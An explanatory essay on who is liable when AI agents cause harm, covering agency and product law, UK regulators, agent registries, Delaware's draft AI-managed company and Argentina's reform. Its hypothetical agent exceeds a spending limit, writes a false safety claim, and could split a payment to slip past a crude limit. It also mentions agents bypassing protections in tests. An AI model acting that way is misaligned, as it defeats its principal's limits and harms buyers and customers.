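The factory wants its $45,000, but Ben objects that he never authorised the order. Courts have long treated a computer as the tool of whoever uses it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024) cites a 1972 American case in which a court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. An American statute from 2000 also recognises contracts made by "electronic agents", provided that the software's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

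If Ben had sent a human buyer, agency law would apply. The buyer could commit Ben to any order Ben had authorized or had led the factory to believe he had authorized. A buyer who exceeded both kinds of authority would usually have to compensate the factory personally for claiming authority he lacked. An AI agent has no money to pay that compensation. Bristows' *Spotlight on agentic AI* treats it as an open question whether AI agents are agents in the legal sense.

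If a court treats the agent as Ben's tool, his private limit doesn't affect the factory's claim, and he owes the full $45,000. If it applies agency law instead, Ben might not be liable, and the factory would have nobody to sue. The tool theory gives the fairer result, since Ben chose the agent and could have asked his bank to block large payments. That result would be less fair if the agent had mentioned the limit in its emails and the factory had shipped the heaters anyway.

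Payments raise the same problem for banks. The law firm Freshfields (2026) says a central question is who pays when an agent exceeds a customer's spending limit. It suggests a possible analogy with Britain's treatment of fraud victims who are tricked into sending money, where the sending and receiving banks now share most of the loss. But if Ben's agent overspends, the fault lies with his own software rather than a criminal.

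Contract law has more trouble with mistakes than with limits. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led a trading program owned by the company B2C2 to sell at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades. It could have justified this if B2C2 had known that the buyers were making a mistake, but a program has no knowledge in the legal sense. The judges therefore examined what the programmer had known when writing it, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found for B2C2. This approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but nobody wrote a rule that led Ben's agent to the word "bathrooms", so there is no programmer's knowledge to examine.

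### The false description

Carla's claim is the easiest. She bought a heater that did not match its description, and under European sales law the seller answers for that whether or not he was careless. Britain's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, takes the same approach. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

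The best-known case on such statements is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that Moffatt could book a flight at once and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards. The airline did not allow this and refused Moffatt a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline had to take reasonable care to ensure the whole website was accurate. It also found that a customer had no reason to trust the page on bereavement travel more than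 the chatbot. The tribunal awarded the customer, Moffatt, 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

The Air Canada chatbot case is weaker authority than its fame suggests. Hedley (2024), a legal scholar, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. According to a report that Sookman cites, the chatbot didn't use AI. Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot, and apparently did not rely on any disclaimer in its terms. Another company could accept that it answers for its chatbot and still win by showing that it took reasonable care.

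### Harm that nobody foresaw

Carla's friend has no contract with Ben, so she needs another basis for her claim, such as negligence. She would then have to show that Ben was careless and that the harm was foreseeable. If Ben's agent wrote 2,000 listings and he read 100 of them at random, he had a 5% chance of seeing the one about the bathroom. Courts have no settled standard for deciding whether checking such a sample is careful enough.

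The friend would have an easier case if a human employee had written the listing carelessly. An employer generally has to pay for an employee's negligence at work, however well it supervised the employee. Clifford Chance's *Who is responsible for agentic AI* points out that this doctrine does not work when there is no obvious human agent. Software cannot be negligent, so the friend has to show that Ben or one of the companies behind the agent was at fault. She may therefore recover less for the same burns because a machine wrote the listing.

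Ben may also say that he could not have predicted this particular lie. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and they cite several older cases. In one, workmen in Edinburgh left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in 1958, and a boy was burned when one fell in and exploded. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns were a predictable result of leaving lamps where children might play, and the House of Lords held the Post Office liable. Blycha and colleagues add that agents have exceeded their instructions in enough published incidents for users to expect it.

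That answers Ben, because false claims are an obvious risk of letting software write advertisements. It is less convincing when an agent does something more unusual. If the agent had broken into a rival's website to delete its reviews, a court would have to decide whether "an agent exceeding its instructions" describes a single kind of harm or covers too many different kinds to be treated as one.

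Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, added by AB 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule would cover Ben, the service and the developer. They could still present other defences, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and argue that somebody else was at fault.

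The prohibition has a modest effect. Ben cannot say "the AI did it", but he can say "I could not have known it would do this", which relies on much the same facts. He can also blame the service, which can blame the developer. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". It does establish early on that someone in the chain has to explain the harm, and it stops a developer from using a model's independence as a defense.

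### Claims against the service and the developer

Under European product liability law, the friend would not have to prove carelessness. But a claim over the heater itself would probably fail. The factory would reply that the heater was safe for the use the factory had described, and Ben, as a distributor, could avoid liability by identifying a manufacturer inside the European Union.

The friend could instead claim that the agent was the defective product. A new EU directive treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Blycha and colleagues note that a court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after it is sold. The court may also presume the defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The friend could then claim against the service as the maker of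 the finished agent, and perhaps against the developer as the maker of a component. Both would argue that a false sentence in an advertisement is too remote a cause of a burn. No court has yet decided such a claim.

The directive covers injury and damage to property or data, but not purely financial loss. If the listing had falsely promised lower electricity bills and 3,000 customers had each lost €40, none of them could have claimed under the directive. American law is less settled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app to go ahead, but courts have often treated software as a service rather than a product.

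Ben wants the service to reimburse him, but he will probably find that he agreed to bear the risk. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026), suppliers typically provide such software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy, and a customer may be fully liable even after setting the agent up correctly. A bank with a large legal department can negotiate better terms, but other customers are left with the cost, even though they know less about the model than the supplier does.

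The service may also have its own interests. A human buyer owes Ben loyalty and must not take a commission from the factory behind his back. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that developers and deployers can steer agents to put the companies' interests ahead of users', and that nothing requires them to disclose such conflicts. It proposes a duty of loyalty for companies whose agents serve consumers, at least in fields such as finance and health care. That duty would matter to Ben if the agent had chosen the Milan factory because the factory paid the service.

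Courts have begun to consider suppliers' responsibility more directly. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent. The legal agent in that claim was Workday itself, a legal person with money, rather than its software. On 16 November 2026 the State of California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards. Blycha and colleagues see that case as a test of what a developer must do before anything goes wrong.

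A developer knows its model best but may have little control over how it is used. It did not see Ben's instruction or the factory's description. If it published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, it cannot switch off a copy that misbehaves. So the duties a court could fairly impose on it concern how it trained and tested the model, more than what happened to Carla's heater.

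### What British regulators expect

Britain has chosen to rely on existing law. On 30 October 2026 the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the data protection regulator ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom issued a joint statement through their Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) on personal AI agents, which act for individual users. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law and regulation apply to these agents, what each regulator is already doing, and how they will work together as use grows. As Loosemore (2026) summarises it in *Latest Agentic Score*, the law still applies, not least to companies that offer agents to consumers.

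On 16 November the regulators wrote to the Chancellor and three other ministers about what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market. They wanted these firms to talk to them before launch, and complained that engagement "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore broadly welcomes both documents but objects that they are mostly about consumers. The government has not published a position on agents that use public services for people, where a mistake could leave somebody without a benefit payment.

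The ICO had taken a similar position a few weeks earlier, after asking OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agents that bypassed protections during tests. One of its directors said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", as Neely (2026) reports in *AI agents*. The ICO found nobody in breach. It opened a six-week call for evidence to shape guidance and a statutory code, and told the government that current ways of training models are hard to reconcile with data protection law.

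Businesses mostly favour this approach. IAPP's *UK DRCF highlights risk-based approach to agentic AI* reports that organisations want more clarity on how existing rules apply to agents, not a new statute specifically for them. The *Response to call for views* (2025) from UK Finance, the banks' association, describes the position on liability as unclear but also warns against premature guidance. Unclear rules suit a large bank better than they suit Ben, because the bank can specify who is liable in its own contracts.

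### Names for agents

All of these rules assume that the injured person can find out whose agent it was. The factory in Milan received only emails and a payment, and Carla saw only a shop name. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites figures from the security company Arkose Labs, which classed 77.4% of the AI agent sessions it observed as legitimate. In 97.7% of those legitimate sessions, the website received no verified information about the agent or its principal. Arkose Labs has a commercial interest in making the problem look large, and its own software decided which sessions were legitimate. Even so, website operators can seldom check whom they are dealing with.

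*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. Gillian Hadfield has called for registration that ties each agent to someone who answers for it. This would work like a number plate, which lets an injured cyclist find a car's owner without making the car a legal person. Financial firms discuss a version under the name "know your agent". Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, lists the questions it would cover: whom the agent acts for, what it may do, how its authority is documented, what records exist, and who is liable.

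In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that they act like fiduciaries, whom the law obliges to put a client first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. Blycha and colleagues go further than a registry and propose software that would check each of an agent's acts against its owner's written authority and the law in force at that moment. The owner could revoke the authority at any time. Somebody would have to translate the law into a form that software can apply, and words such as "reasonable" will not translate easily.

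A register could also hold a record of past conduct, so that the factory could see whether an agent's earlier orders had led to disputes. This has several costs:

- A log of everything Ben's agent does is also a log of Ben's purchases, prices and plans.
- Whoever keeps the records for millions of agents learns a great deal about the economy and gains power over who may trade.
- A bad record deters nobody who can start again. If a new identifier costs $5 and the bad record costs $200 in lost sales, Ben will buy a new identifier.
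- An old record may describe a different agent. The developer may have replaced the model last week, or Ben may have changed the instructions this morning.

The last two problems are smaller if the record belongs to Ben, because he cannot replace himself for $5. But the record would then mainly measure how carefully Ben uses agents. That is useful to the factory, though a buyer who wants to know whether a particular model invents safety claims would still need separate tests.

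### Werbach's register

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, borrows more from company law. Registering a company gives its owners limited liability, and Werbach would similarly reward people for registering their agents. The proposal has three levels:

1. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier, so that courts and customers can tell which agent acted.
2. Standard registration creates a "legal-governance object" with defined attributes and gives the people behind it legal protections.
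3. Full registration also requires a surety bond, money set aside to pay claims, and a contract that both people and computers can read, which governs disputes.

Limited liability is the incentive to register. Courts could withdraw it by "piercing the veil", as they do when owners abuse a company. Werbach expects insurers to use the records to estimate risks and sell policies, which would attract more registrations without a government mandate.

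Suppose Ben's agent has full registration with a $50,000 bond, and Carla and her friend win $200,000. The bond pays a quarter of that quickly. If the protection caps Ben's liability at the bond, they lose the other $150,000 unless a court pierces the veil. Under present law Ben would owe the full amount he was liable for, though they might wait years for it and he might not have it. The scheme therefore helps people with small claims but could leave those with large claims worse off.

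Voluntary registration will also appeal to people who expect their agents to cause expensive harm and want a cap on what they owe, as well as to careful users who want to reassure customers. Fraudsters will stay away. Werbach proposes requirements that rise with the risk, but this works only if somebody can estimate the risk of an agent with no history. Requiring a bond without capping liability would avoid much of the difficulty, but fewer people would register.

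### Controls built into the software

Deven Desai, a legal scholar, and Mark Riedl, a computer scientist, are less worried. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025) they argue that the way software interacts with other software can discipline AI agents, perhaps more effectively than rules made for human agents. They also want designers to use value-alignment methods to help users prevent or correct an agent's actions. People would remain responsible, and agents would not become legal persons.

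Ben's $30,000 spending limit shows why this is attractive. A human buyer with a company card can ignore the limit, and Ben can only dismiss him afterwards. If the bank's system rejects any larger payment, the agent cannot make it, regardless of what it has concluded about heaters. The factory's ordering system could likewise require Ben to confirm orders, and the marketplace could hold every listing that mentions safety until a person approves it.

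These controls work best on things that a computer can measure. A program can easily check whether a payment is above $30,000, but not whether the claim "safe for bathrooms" is true. A capable agent may also get around a crude limit, for example by splitting the order into two payments of $22,500, and the marketplace may not want to delay sales. So design can prevent many disputes about authority, but fewer about honesty.

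### Responsibility without control

The main objection to present law is that it may make someone nominally responsible for agents whose actions they cannot follow. If Ben's agent takes 5,000 steps a day and he spends ten seconds reading each one, he needs almost 14 hours to read a day's log. He will read a sample instead, or ask another agent to read the log, and that agent may make the same mistakes as the first.

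In a company, the person held responsible for an AI agent is often an employee. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) takes its title from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who compared people blamed for the failures of automated systems to the part of a car that absorbs a crash. The article describes a September 2026 panel of AI experts, 72% of whom agreed that governance will fail if it treats agents as autonomous decision makers. One panellist called that phrase "blame laundering with better vocabulary". SmarterArticles replies that naming one human owner can also launder blame, by moving it to an employee who did not design the system and had little power to stop it.

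This is a good reason to hold the company liable rather than whoever clicked "approve", but a weaker reason to abandon the present approach, because someone can pay for a mistake without having understood it. Shareholders bear the cost of mistakes by employees they have never met, and Ben can compensate Carla for a listing he never read. There is more reason for him to bear the loss than for Carla to, because he chose to use the agent and hoped to keep the profit.

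The objection is stronger when applied to prevention, which does depend on understanding, or at least on control. Ben will not become more careful if care makes no difference, but he may use the agent for fewer things or pay for a safer one. A rule that made him liable without proof of fault would encourage both, and would also close the gap that left Carla's friend worse off than if an employee had written the listing. Blycha and colleagues worry that such strict liability would put people off using agents unless they could trace and insure the risk. That is a reason to build registers and insurance alongside the rule. It also assumes that the liable company has human managers who respond to the risk and enough money to pay, which an AI-run company may lack.

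The approach is weakest where many agents each contribute a little. Suppose Ben's agent had copied "safe for bathrooms" from a competitor's listing, and the competitor's agent had taken it from a supplier's summary that a third agent wrote. Carla's friend would need records from three businesses to show where the error began. In a survey of 300 business leaders that Stojan cites, only 26% were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident, even though they would be examining their own systems.

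## Proposals to let AI agents manage companies

Carla can sue over her heater because Ben is legally responsible for the AI agent that sold it. Since 2014, some lawyers have argued that American law already allows a company that nobody owns. Delaware and Argentina are considering a less radical arrangement, in which an AI agent manages a company but somebody still owns it.

### Companies without members

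The older argument concerns the limited liability company (LLC), an American form whose owners, known as members, set most of its internal rules in a private contract, the operating agreement. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, explained how a member could leave such a company under the control of software. If Ben wanted his heater business to carry on without him, he would take these steps:

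1. He forms an LLC with himself as its only member.
2. He adopts an operating agreement under which the company does whatever the AI agent decides.
3. He transfers the stock, the website and the money to the company.
4. He resigns as a member without naming a successor.

The software would not itself be a legal person, but it would control one, which for most purposes would be just as useful.

The last step is the doubtful one because, under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law that many states have adopted, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. This rule is not on the act's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change, so Bayern concluded that Ben's agreement could override it. If a court disagreed, Ben could try forming two LLCs that own each other, so that each would have a member, though not a human one.

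Scherer replied in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that courts would not accept a company without members. The model act defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so it is unclear what would bind the company after the last member left. An unpaid creditor would also probably be the one to bring the question to court, and the judge would have little reason to prefer a reading that allowed a memberless company. No court is known to have upheld one, and Scherer's prediction seems more likely to be right. Ben could still try to set one up without asking for approval, because registrars do not usually see operating agreements.

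Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, agreed with Bayern but found the result alarming. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) argues that companies without human controllers would have their greatest advantage over other companies in crime. A smuggling business of this kind, for example, would have nobody who could be arrested or might confess. LoPucki also doubted that any one government could stop such companies. American states seldom know who controls the companies they register, they compete for registration fees, and a company can quickly move its registration to a more permissive place.

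When LoPucki wrote, no software could run a business. Agents can now run a small shop, so the warning has become more practical. Banks still generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it, and a developer can cut off an agent's access to its model. But a company could avoid both obstacles by holding cryptocurrency and running a model with published weights on rented computers. Secrecy has also become a bigger problem, because in March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their owners.

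### Companies that run on a blockchain

Some organisations already leave decisions to a much simpler kind of software. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) keeps its money and rules in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold jointly. The programs make payments when certain conditions are met, and people who own the organisation's tokens vote on proposals. An early example, The DAO, raised about $150 million in 2016 and lost roughly a third of it when somebody exploited a flaw in its code. No manager had the authority to stop the withdrawals. Investors got their money back only because most of the people running the blockchain agreed to alter its records.

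In 2023 a federal judge in California let a case proceed on the theory that the token holders of an unregistered decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) were partners, which could make each of them liable for all its debts. A DAO can avoid this risk by registering as a company. Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021, and the Marshall Islands passed a similar law in 2022. Both laws allowed an algorithm to manage the company, though Wyoming's originally required that someone could still update the programs.

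*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that several American states recognise businesses governed through blockchain software, known as decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), but that Delaware's plan stands out because it would specifically let AI agents serve as managers. The DAO laws are a limited precedent for AI agents. A DAO's program applies conditions that a person wrote in advance, and people usually vote on anything new, whereas an AI agent makes decisions itself, such as how to describe a heater.

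### How far Delaware has got

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft bill *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create a new type of company, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC). The 36-page draft is dated 2 June, and the local news site Spotlight Delaware posted it that month. The new type could spread widely because nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered in Delaware, including more than two thirds of the Fortune 500.

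Delaware's AIC draft has no sponsor or number, and Quinn reports that nobody had introduced it as of 19 November, though headlines about Delaware "proposing" the AIC can suggest that a bill is before the legislature. State Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the subcommittee that worked on the draft, expects the General Assembly to consider it in 2027 at the earliest. It would need the votes of three fifths of the members of each house because it creates a tax. The draft is addressed to the legislature of 2025 and 2026, so any bill lawmakers introduce in 2027 may well differ.

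Delaware's work began with a legislative resolution asking the state's AI Commission to draft a law for testing AI agents in corporate governance, Delaware News reported. By December 2025, Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez had formed a group to study how such a test could work, according to the Delaware AI Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). Norm Ai, a legal AI company, leads the partnership with her office, according to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*.

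In July, Norm Ai's chief executive and Secretary of State Patibanda-Sanchez publicly argued for the new type of company together. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the secretary would run the programme and the chief executive founded the firm building it. The state also has a financial interest. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez told a June meeting that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to that income. These interests are a reason to read the draft closely before relying on its supporters' descriptions, though they don't make it a bad draft.

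### Owner and manager

An AIC would have exactly one owner, its member. The general rules allow the member to be an individual or a Delaware company, but the trial admits only organisations formed under Delaware law. To apply, Ben would therefore first have to form an ordinary Delaware company, which would own the AIC. One AIC could not own another, which prevents anyone from hiding the ordinary owner behind a chain of AICs.

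The draft also rules out Bayern's last step. An AIC with no member dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot change this.

The manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that makes autonomous decisions and acts towards set goals "without routine human supervision". It runs the business, can make contracts for the company, and can decide to pay profits to the member. It must keep a signed record of every action it takes. The company may do anything lawful except banking. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant, John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the corporate lawyer who was the main drafter, did not rule it out but doubted that any company would try.

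Zeberkiewicz also told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file and defend lawsuits, but under the draft only the member may start a case in the company's name. The member can also change the agent's training or abilities, and must amend the operating agreement only if its summary of them becomes inaccurate. If the AIC loses its manager, the member must run the business itself and appoint another agent within 30 days.

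No human has to approve the AI agent's decisions. The application must name an individual as a contact for the state, and the member must swear that it is technically able to terminate the AI agent. The AIC also needs a registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers for it and has a real office in Delaware where an individual is usually present. Carla could therefore hand her claim to someone, though that person might know nothing about heaters.

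Under the draft, the member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, while the AI manager only has to comply with the operating agreement and the statute. In an ordinary company, the managers normally owe those duties. It makes sense to put them on someone who can pay damages for breaching them, but a member who leaves everything to the agent may make few decisions that the duty of care would cover.

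### What the software knows

The draft also answers the question of what a program knows, which troubled the judges in the Quoine case after a program traded at an absurd price. It presumes that the agent and the AIC know any fact that the agent holds or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". It also presumes that the agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person could have foreseen.

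These presumptions would greatly help an injured person. A language model's training text almost certainly includes many warnings about electric heaters near water, so a judge could presume that the agent knew the risk when it wrote "safe for bathrooms". The AIC might rebut the presumption, but would have to produce the evidence. The rule could be too broad, because a model capable of proving difficult theorems can "derive" facts that no human manager would have worked out.

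However, the presumptions apply only to the agent and the AIC, not to the member. They make it easier to win a lawsuit against the AIC but do not ensure that anyone can pay.

### Capital and the owner's protection

Ben's main reason to form an AIC would be its protection from liability. The AIC's debts are its own, and nobody can make the member pay merely because the company was its instrument or its agent. This last protection applies only if the AIC was "adequately capitalized" at the time of the act in question. It then had to meet five conditions:

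- It could continue as a going concern.
- It had enough capital for its line of business.
- It could pay its debts as they fell due.
- Its assets exceeded its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount.
- It held at least that minimum in cash or very safe short-term securities.

The Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. Suppose it is $100,000, and an AIC has $500,000 in assets, including $80,000 in cash. If the AIC owes $350,000, it passes the fourth test with $50,000 to spare but fails the fifth. The member would lose the protection until the AIC moved another $20,000 into cash. Ordinary Delaware LLCs face no such minimum.

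Even an adequately capitalised AIC does not protect a member who used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or who allowed business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. The draft uses "wilful" more broadly than usual, to include violations where the person should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct.

Insurance is optional, and the only clause on it covers liability connected with being a member. That clause is designed to protect the owner more than anyone the company injures. A requirement to insure against injuries would have helped Carla more and given an insurer a reason to inspect the agent before it began trading.

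Suppose Ben's AIC has $500,000 and no debts, and sells heaters to a hotel after its agent wrongly describes them as safe for bathrooms. A guest suffers serious burns and wins $2 million. The AIC pays its $500,000, and the guest asks the member for the remaining $1.5 million. The member replies that the AIC met all five conditions on the day the agent wrote the description. The guest can answer that $500,000 was never enough capital for a business selling electric heaters to hotels, and a court would have to decide what "enough" means.

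The guest could also rely on a separate clause that requires the member to keep adding money so that the AIC stays adequately capitalised, and lets creditors enforce this duty. A $2 million judgment makes the AIC insolvent, so the guest could claim that the member must make up the shortfall. That would undo most of the member's limited liability. The member would cite the clause protecting it from the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise", and the draft does not settle which clause prevails.

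Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Financial Times that the protection looked excessively generous and lacked a developed justification, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Zeberkiewicz compares it to the protection any LLC provides. But an LLC does not protect a human manager who personally injures somebody, so the injured person can sue both the company and the manager. In an AIC, the manager is software with no assets, so the injured person has one fewer defendant to sue. The draft offers a capital requirement of unknown size in exchange.

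Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, argue that a legal form creates a defined party to hold responsible and seek damages from, and makes an agent's conduct traceable. They point out that lawyers also contested the modern corporation before everyone adopted it. Traceability is a real gain, but the argument about a defined party is weaker, because present law can usually hold the person or company that used the agent responsible. Where that user is known, an AIC would often replace a defendant who is liable for the full damages with one that pays only from the AIC's own assets.

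### The trial

Before any AIC could trade, its future owner would have to persuade a committee to admit it to a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which a state lets companies operate under relaxed rules and closer supervision. The committee would have ten voting members, including the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of Delaware. It would normally have 30 days to decide, and nobody could appeal its decision in court. The Chief Justice's seat is awkward because disputes over an AIC's trial transactions would go to the Court of Chancery, and the Chief Justice's own court hears appeals from there.

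The applicant explains what it wants to test, who might be harmed, how it would stop the test and which state rules it wants to be exempt from. The agency in charge of a rule can refuse an exemption, and the committee must accept the refusal. Criminal and consumer protection laws still apply to everyone in the trial. Two members of the AI Commission told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which exemptions companies would request, so the benefits and harms of this part of the plan are hard to judge.

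Neither side has said much about a large restriction in the draft. A company may run its test only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. If a court applied those definitions as written, an AIC could sell to a hotel but not to an individual such as Carla, and a shop like Andon Market could not take part. This may be unintended, because the draft also requires AICs to tell their counterparties where to send consumer complaints. Limiting the first trial to business customers would still be sensible, since companies can assess the risk of dealing with an untested manager better than most shoppers can.

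Before it deals with anyone, the AIC must disclose who owns it, that its owner has limited liability, that Delaware does not endorse it, and when the test will end. A customer who goes ahead after this disclosure agrees to bring any dispute only in the Court of Chancery, which has no juries. The hotel guest would not receive this disclosure because they bought nothing from the AIC.

Each test lasts at most 24 months, and the programme lasts 30 months. The state must start the programme within six months of enactment, and the act expires three years after enactment. If the state took the full six months, the programme and the act would end on the same day. The committee's final report is due within six months after the last test, so the duty to publish it could lapse before the deadline unless lawmakers extended the act.

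### Records and closure

The member must keep every record of the test, including everything the agent received or produced, for at least two years after leaving the trial. The member must also report failures and harmful events promptly, send periodic reports, and open its files when the Secretary of State asks. Enforcing these duties would give state officials much more information about an AI-run business than they have about most companies.

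The public would learn much less, because records that the state obtains under the programme are exempt from Delaware's Freedom of Information Act, although officials may share them with other agencies, foreign regulators, auditors and grand juries. The committee must publish the final report but can choose whether to publish interim results. So if ten AICs cheated their customers in the first year, a journalist might have to find out from the customers. An exemption limited to trade secrets and personal data would protect companies without hiding the results of the experiment.

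The draft requires some disclosures that ordinary company law does not. An AIC's public registration must name its owner and state that an AI agent manages it, while an ordinary Delaware LLC can keep its owners' names out of its registration. The company's name must also include "AIC" or the full phrase it stands for. These requirements partly address LoPucki's concern about hidden software, but only for people honest enough to register.

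The Secretary of State could close an AIC immediately if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its owner had broken the law, was about to, or was acting against public policy. The owner could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary chairs. Creditors and the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve the company, for example because it had too little capital. Dissolution would end the company as a legal person but would not stop the software. Someone would still have to switch the software off, so the owner would have to swear in advance that this was possible.

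### Congress asks questions

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. According to TechSpot, Comer requested documents about the AIC, including safety assessments and details of the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do on AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

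In April, the investor Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a digital currency. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to the sandbox initiative.

Comer's question about safety assessments is fair, because the draft requires each applicant to describe its own risks but does not require anyone to test the agent independently before it takes over a company. His threat of federal law is more about who should regulate AI than about what an AIC would do.

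### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government wants to change its general company law without a trial period. In May 2026 it sent the Senate a bill for what the press called non-human corporations. Muñoz (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that the bill would replace a law in force since 1972 and add two forms, automated companies and DAOs. Most of the bill concerns ordinary businesses, including a move to digital paperwork.

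Federico Sturzenegger, Argentina's minister for deregulation, defended the bill before a Senate committee on 24 June. He saw no reason to think that non-human companies would be less safe than others, according to Ybarra (2026) in *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*. Senators and invited experts raised doubts about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. Perfil's *Ex titular de la Inspección General de Justicia* (2026) reports that Daniel Vítolo, a former head of the country's companies regulator, thought the press had exaggerated the bill. Vítolo noted that AI would still not be a legal person in Argentina, and he proposed making it one so that the state could regulate it.

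Accounts of the original bill conflict on whether it made a human responsible. Some say it provided for a human representative and a promoter (the person who sets the company up) with unlimited liability. But iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that the text let software make administrative decisions without specifying any responsible human. Because the bill covers two forms, both accounts may be right about different parts of it.

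Unlimited liability for the promoter would be much stricter than Delaware's rule. If Ben set up an automated company and it owed a burned guest $2 million, he would owe whatever the company could not pay. This would give him a strong reason to choose a reliable agent and buy insurance. But it could also encourage him to pay somebody with no assets to act as the promoter, so the rule works only if the law holds liable the person who really set up the company.

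The committee resumed work on the bill on 11 August, as Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado*. The government gave way on 19 August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that automated companies would need someone who answers for them. iProfesional presents this as requiring a responsible human, and Bullrich did speak of physical, human control. But the wording she outlined would require the governing body to include at least one "persona jurídica" (an organisation with legal personality, such as a company) with enough expertise to control automated systems.

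If the final text keeps that wording, the body responsible for an automated company could be another company with two employees and little money. It might also be another automated company, unless the law forbids this, as Delaware's draft does. The wording was still unsettled in August, and the full Senate was not due to consider the bill before the second week of September.

### Laws that deny AI legal personality

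The American states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have instead passed laws that prevent AI from being a legal person. The laws treat animals and parts of nature in much the same way, because lawmakers also worried that courts might give rights to rivers. Utah's law also bars public bodies from recognising weather or plants as persons.

These bans on AI legal personality would probably not stop Ben from putting software in charge of an ordinary LLC. The legal person is the company, which got that status by registering. The software only determines what the company does, as a spreadsheet or a consultant might. Ben can remain the manager on paper and approve everything the agent proposes, and the bans don't regulate how carefully he reviews those proposals.

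Company law is a somewhat greater obstacle. Directors of a Delaware corporation must be natural persons, and the manager of an LLC must be a "person", a term that covers other companies but not software. The AIC draft therefore counts an AI agent as a person when it acts as the manager. An opponent in Utah could cite that provision to argue that the state must not recognise the arrangement. Supporters would answer that Utah would be recognising only a company with an owner, and that states normally leave a company's internal management to the law of the place where it registered.

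A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI systems from serving as directors, officers or managers. The ban would cover only formal appointments, so a human manager could still approve an AI's decisions without understanding them. To prevent this, a law would have to require human managers to understand the decisions they sign, and courts would find that hard to check.

The table compares the designs, including this informal one, which needs no new law and is probably the most common already.

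| Design | Who decides | Who owns it | Who pays for harm | Who can shut it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
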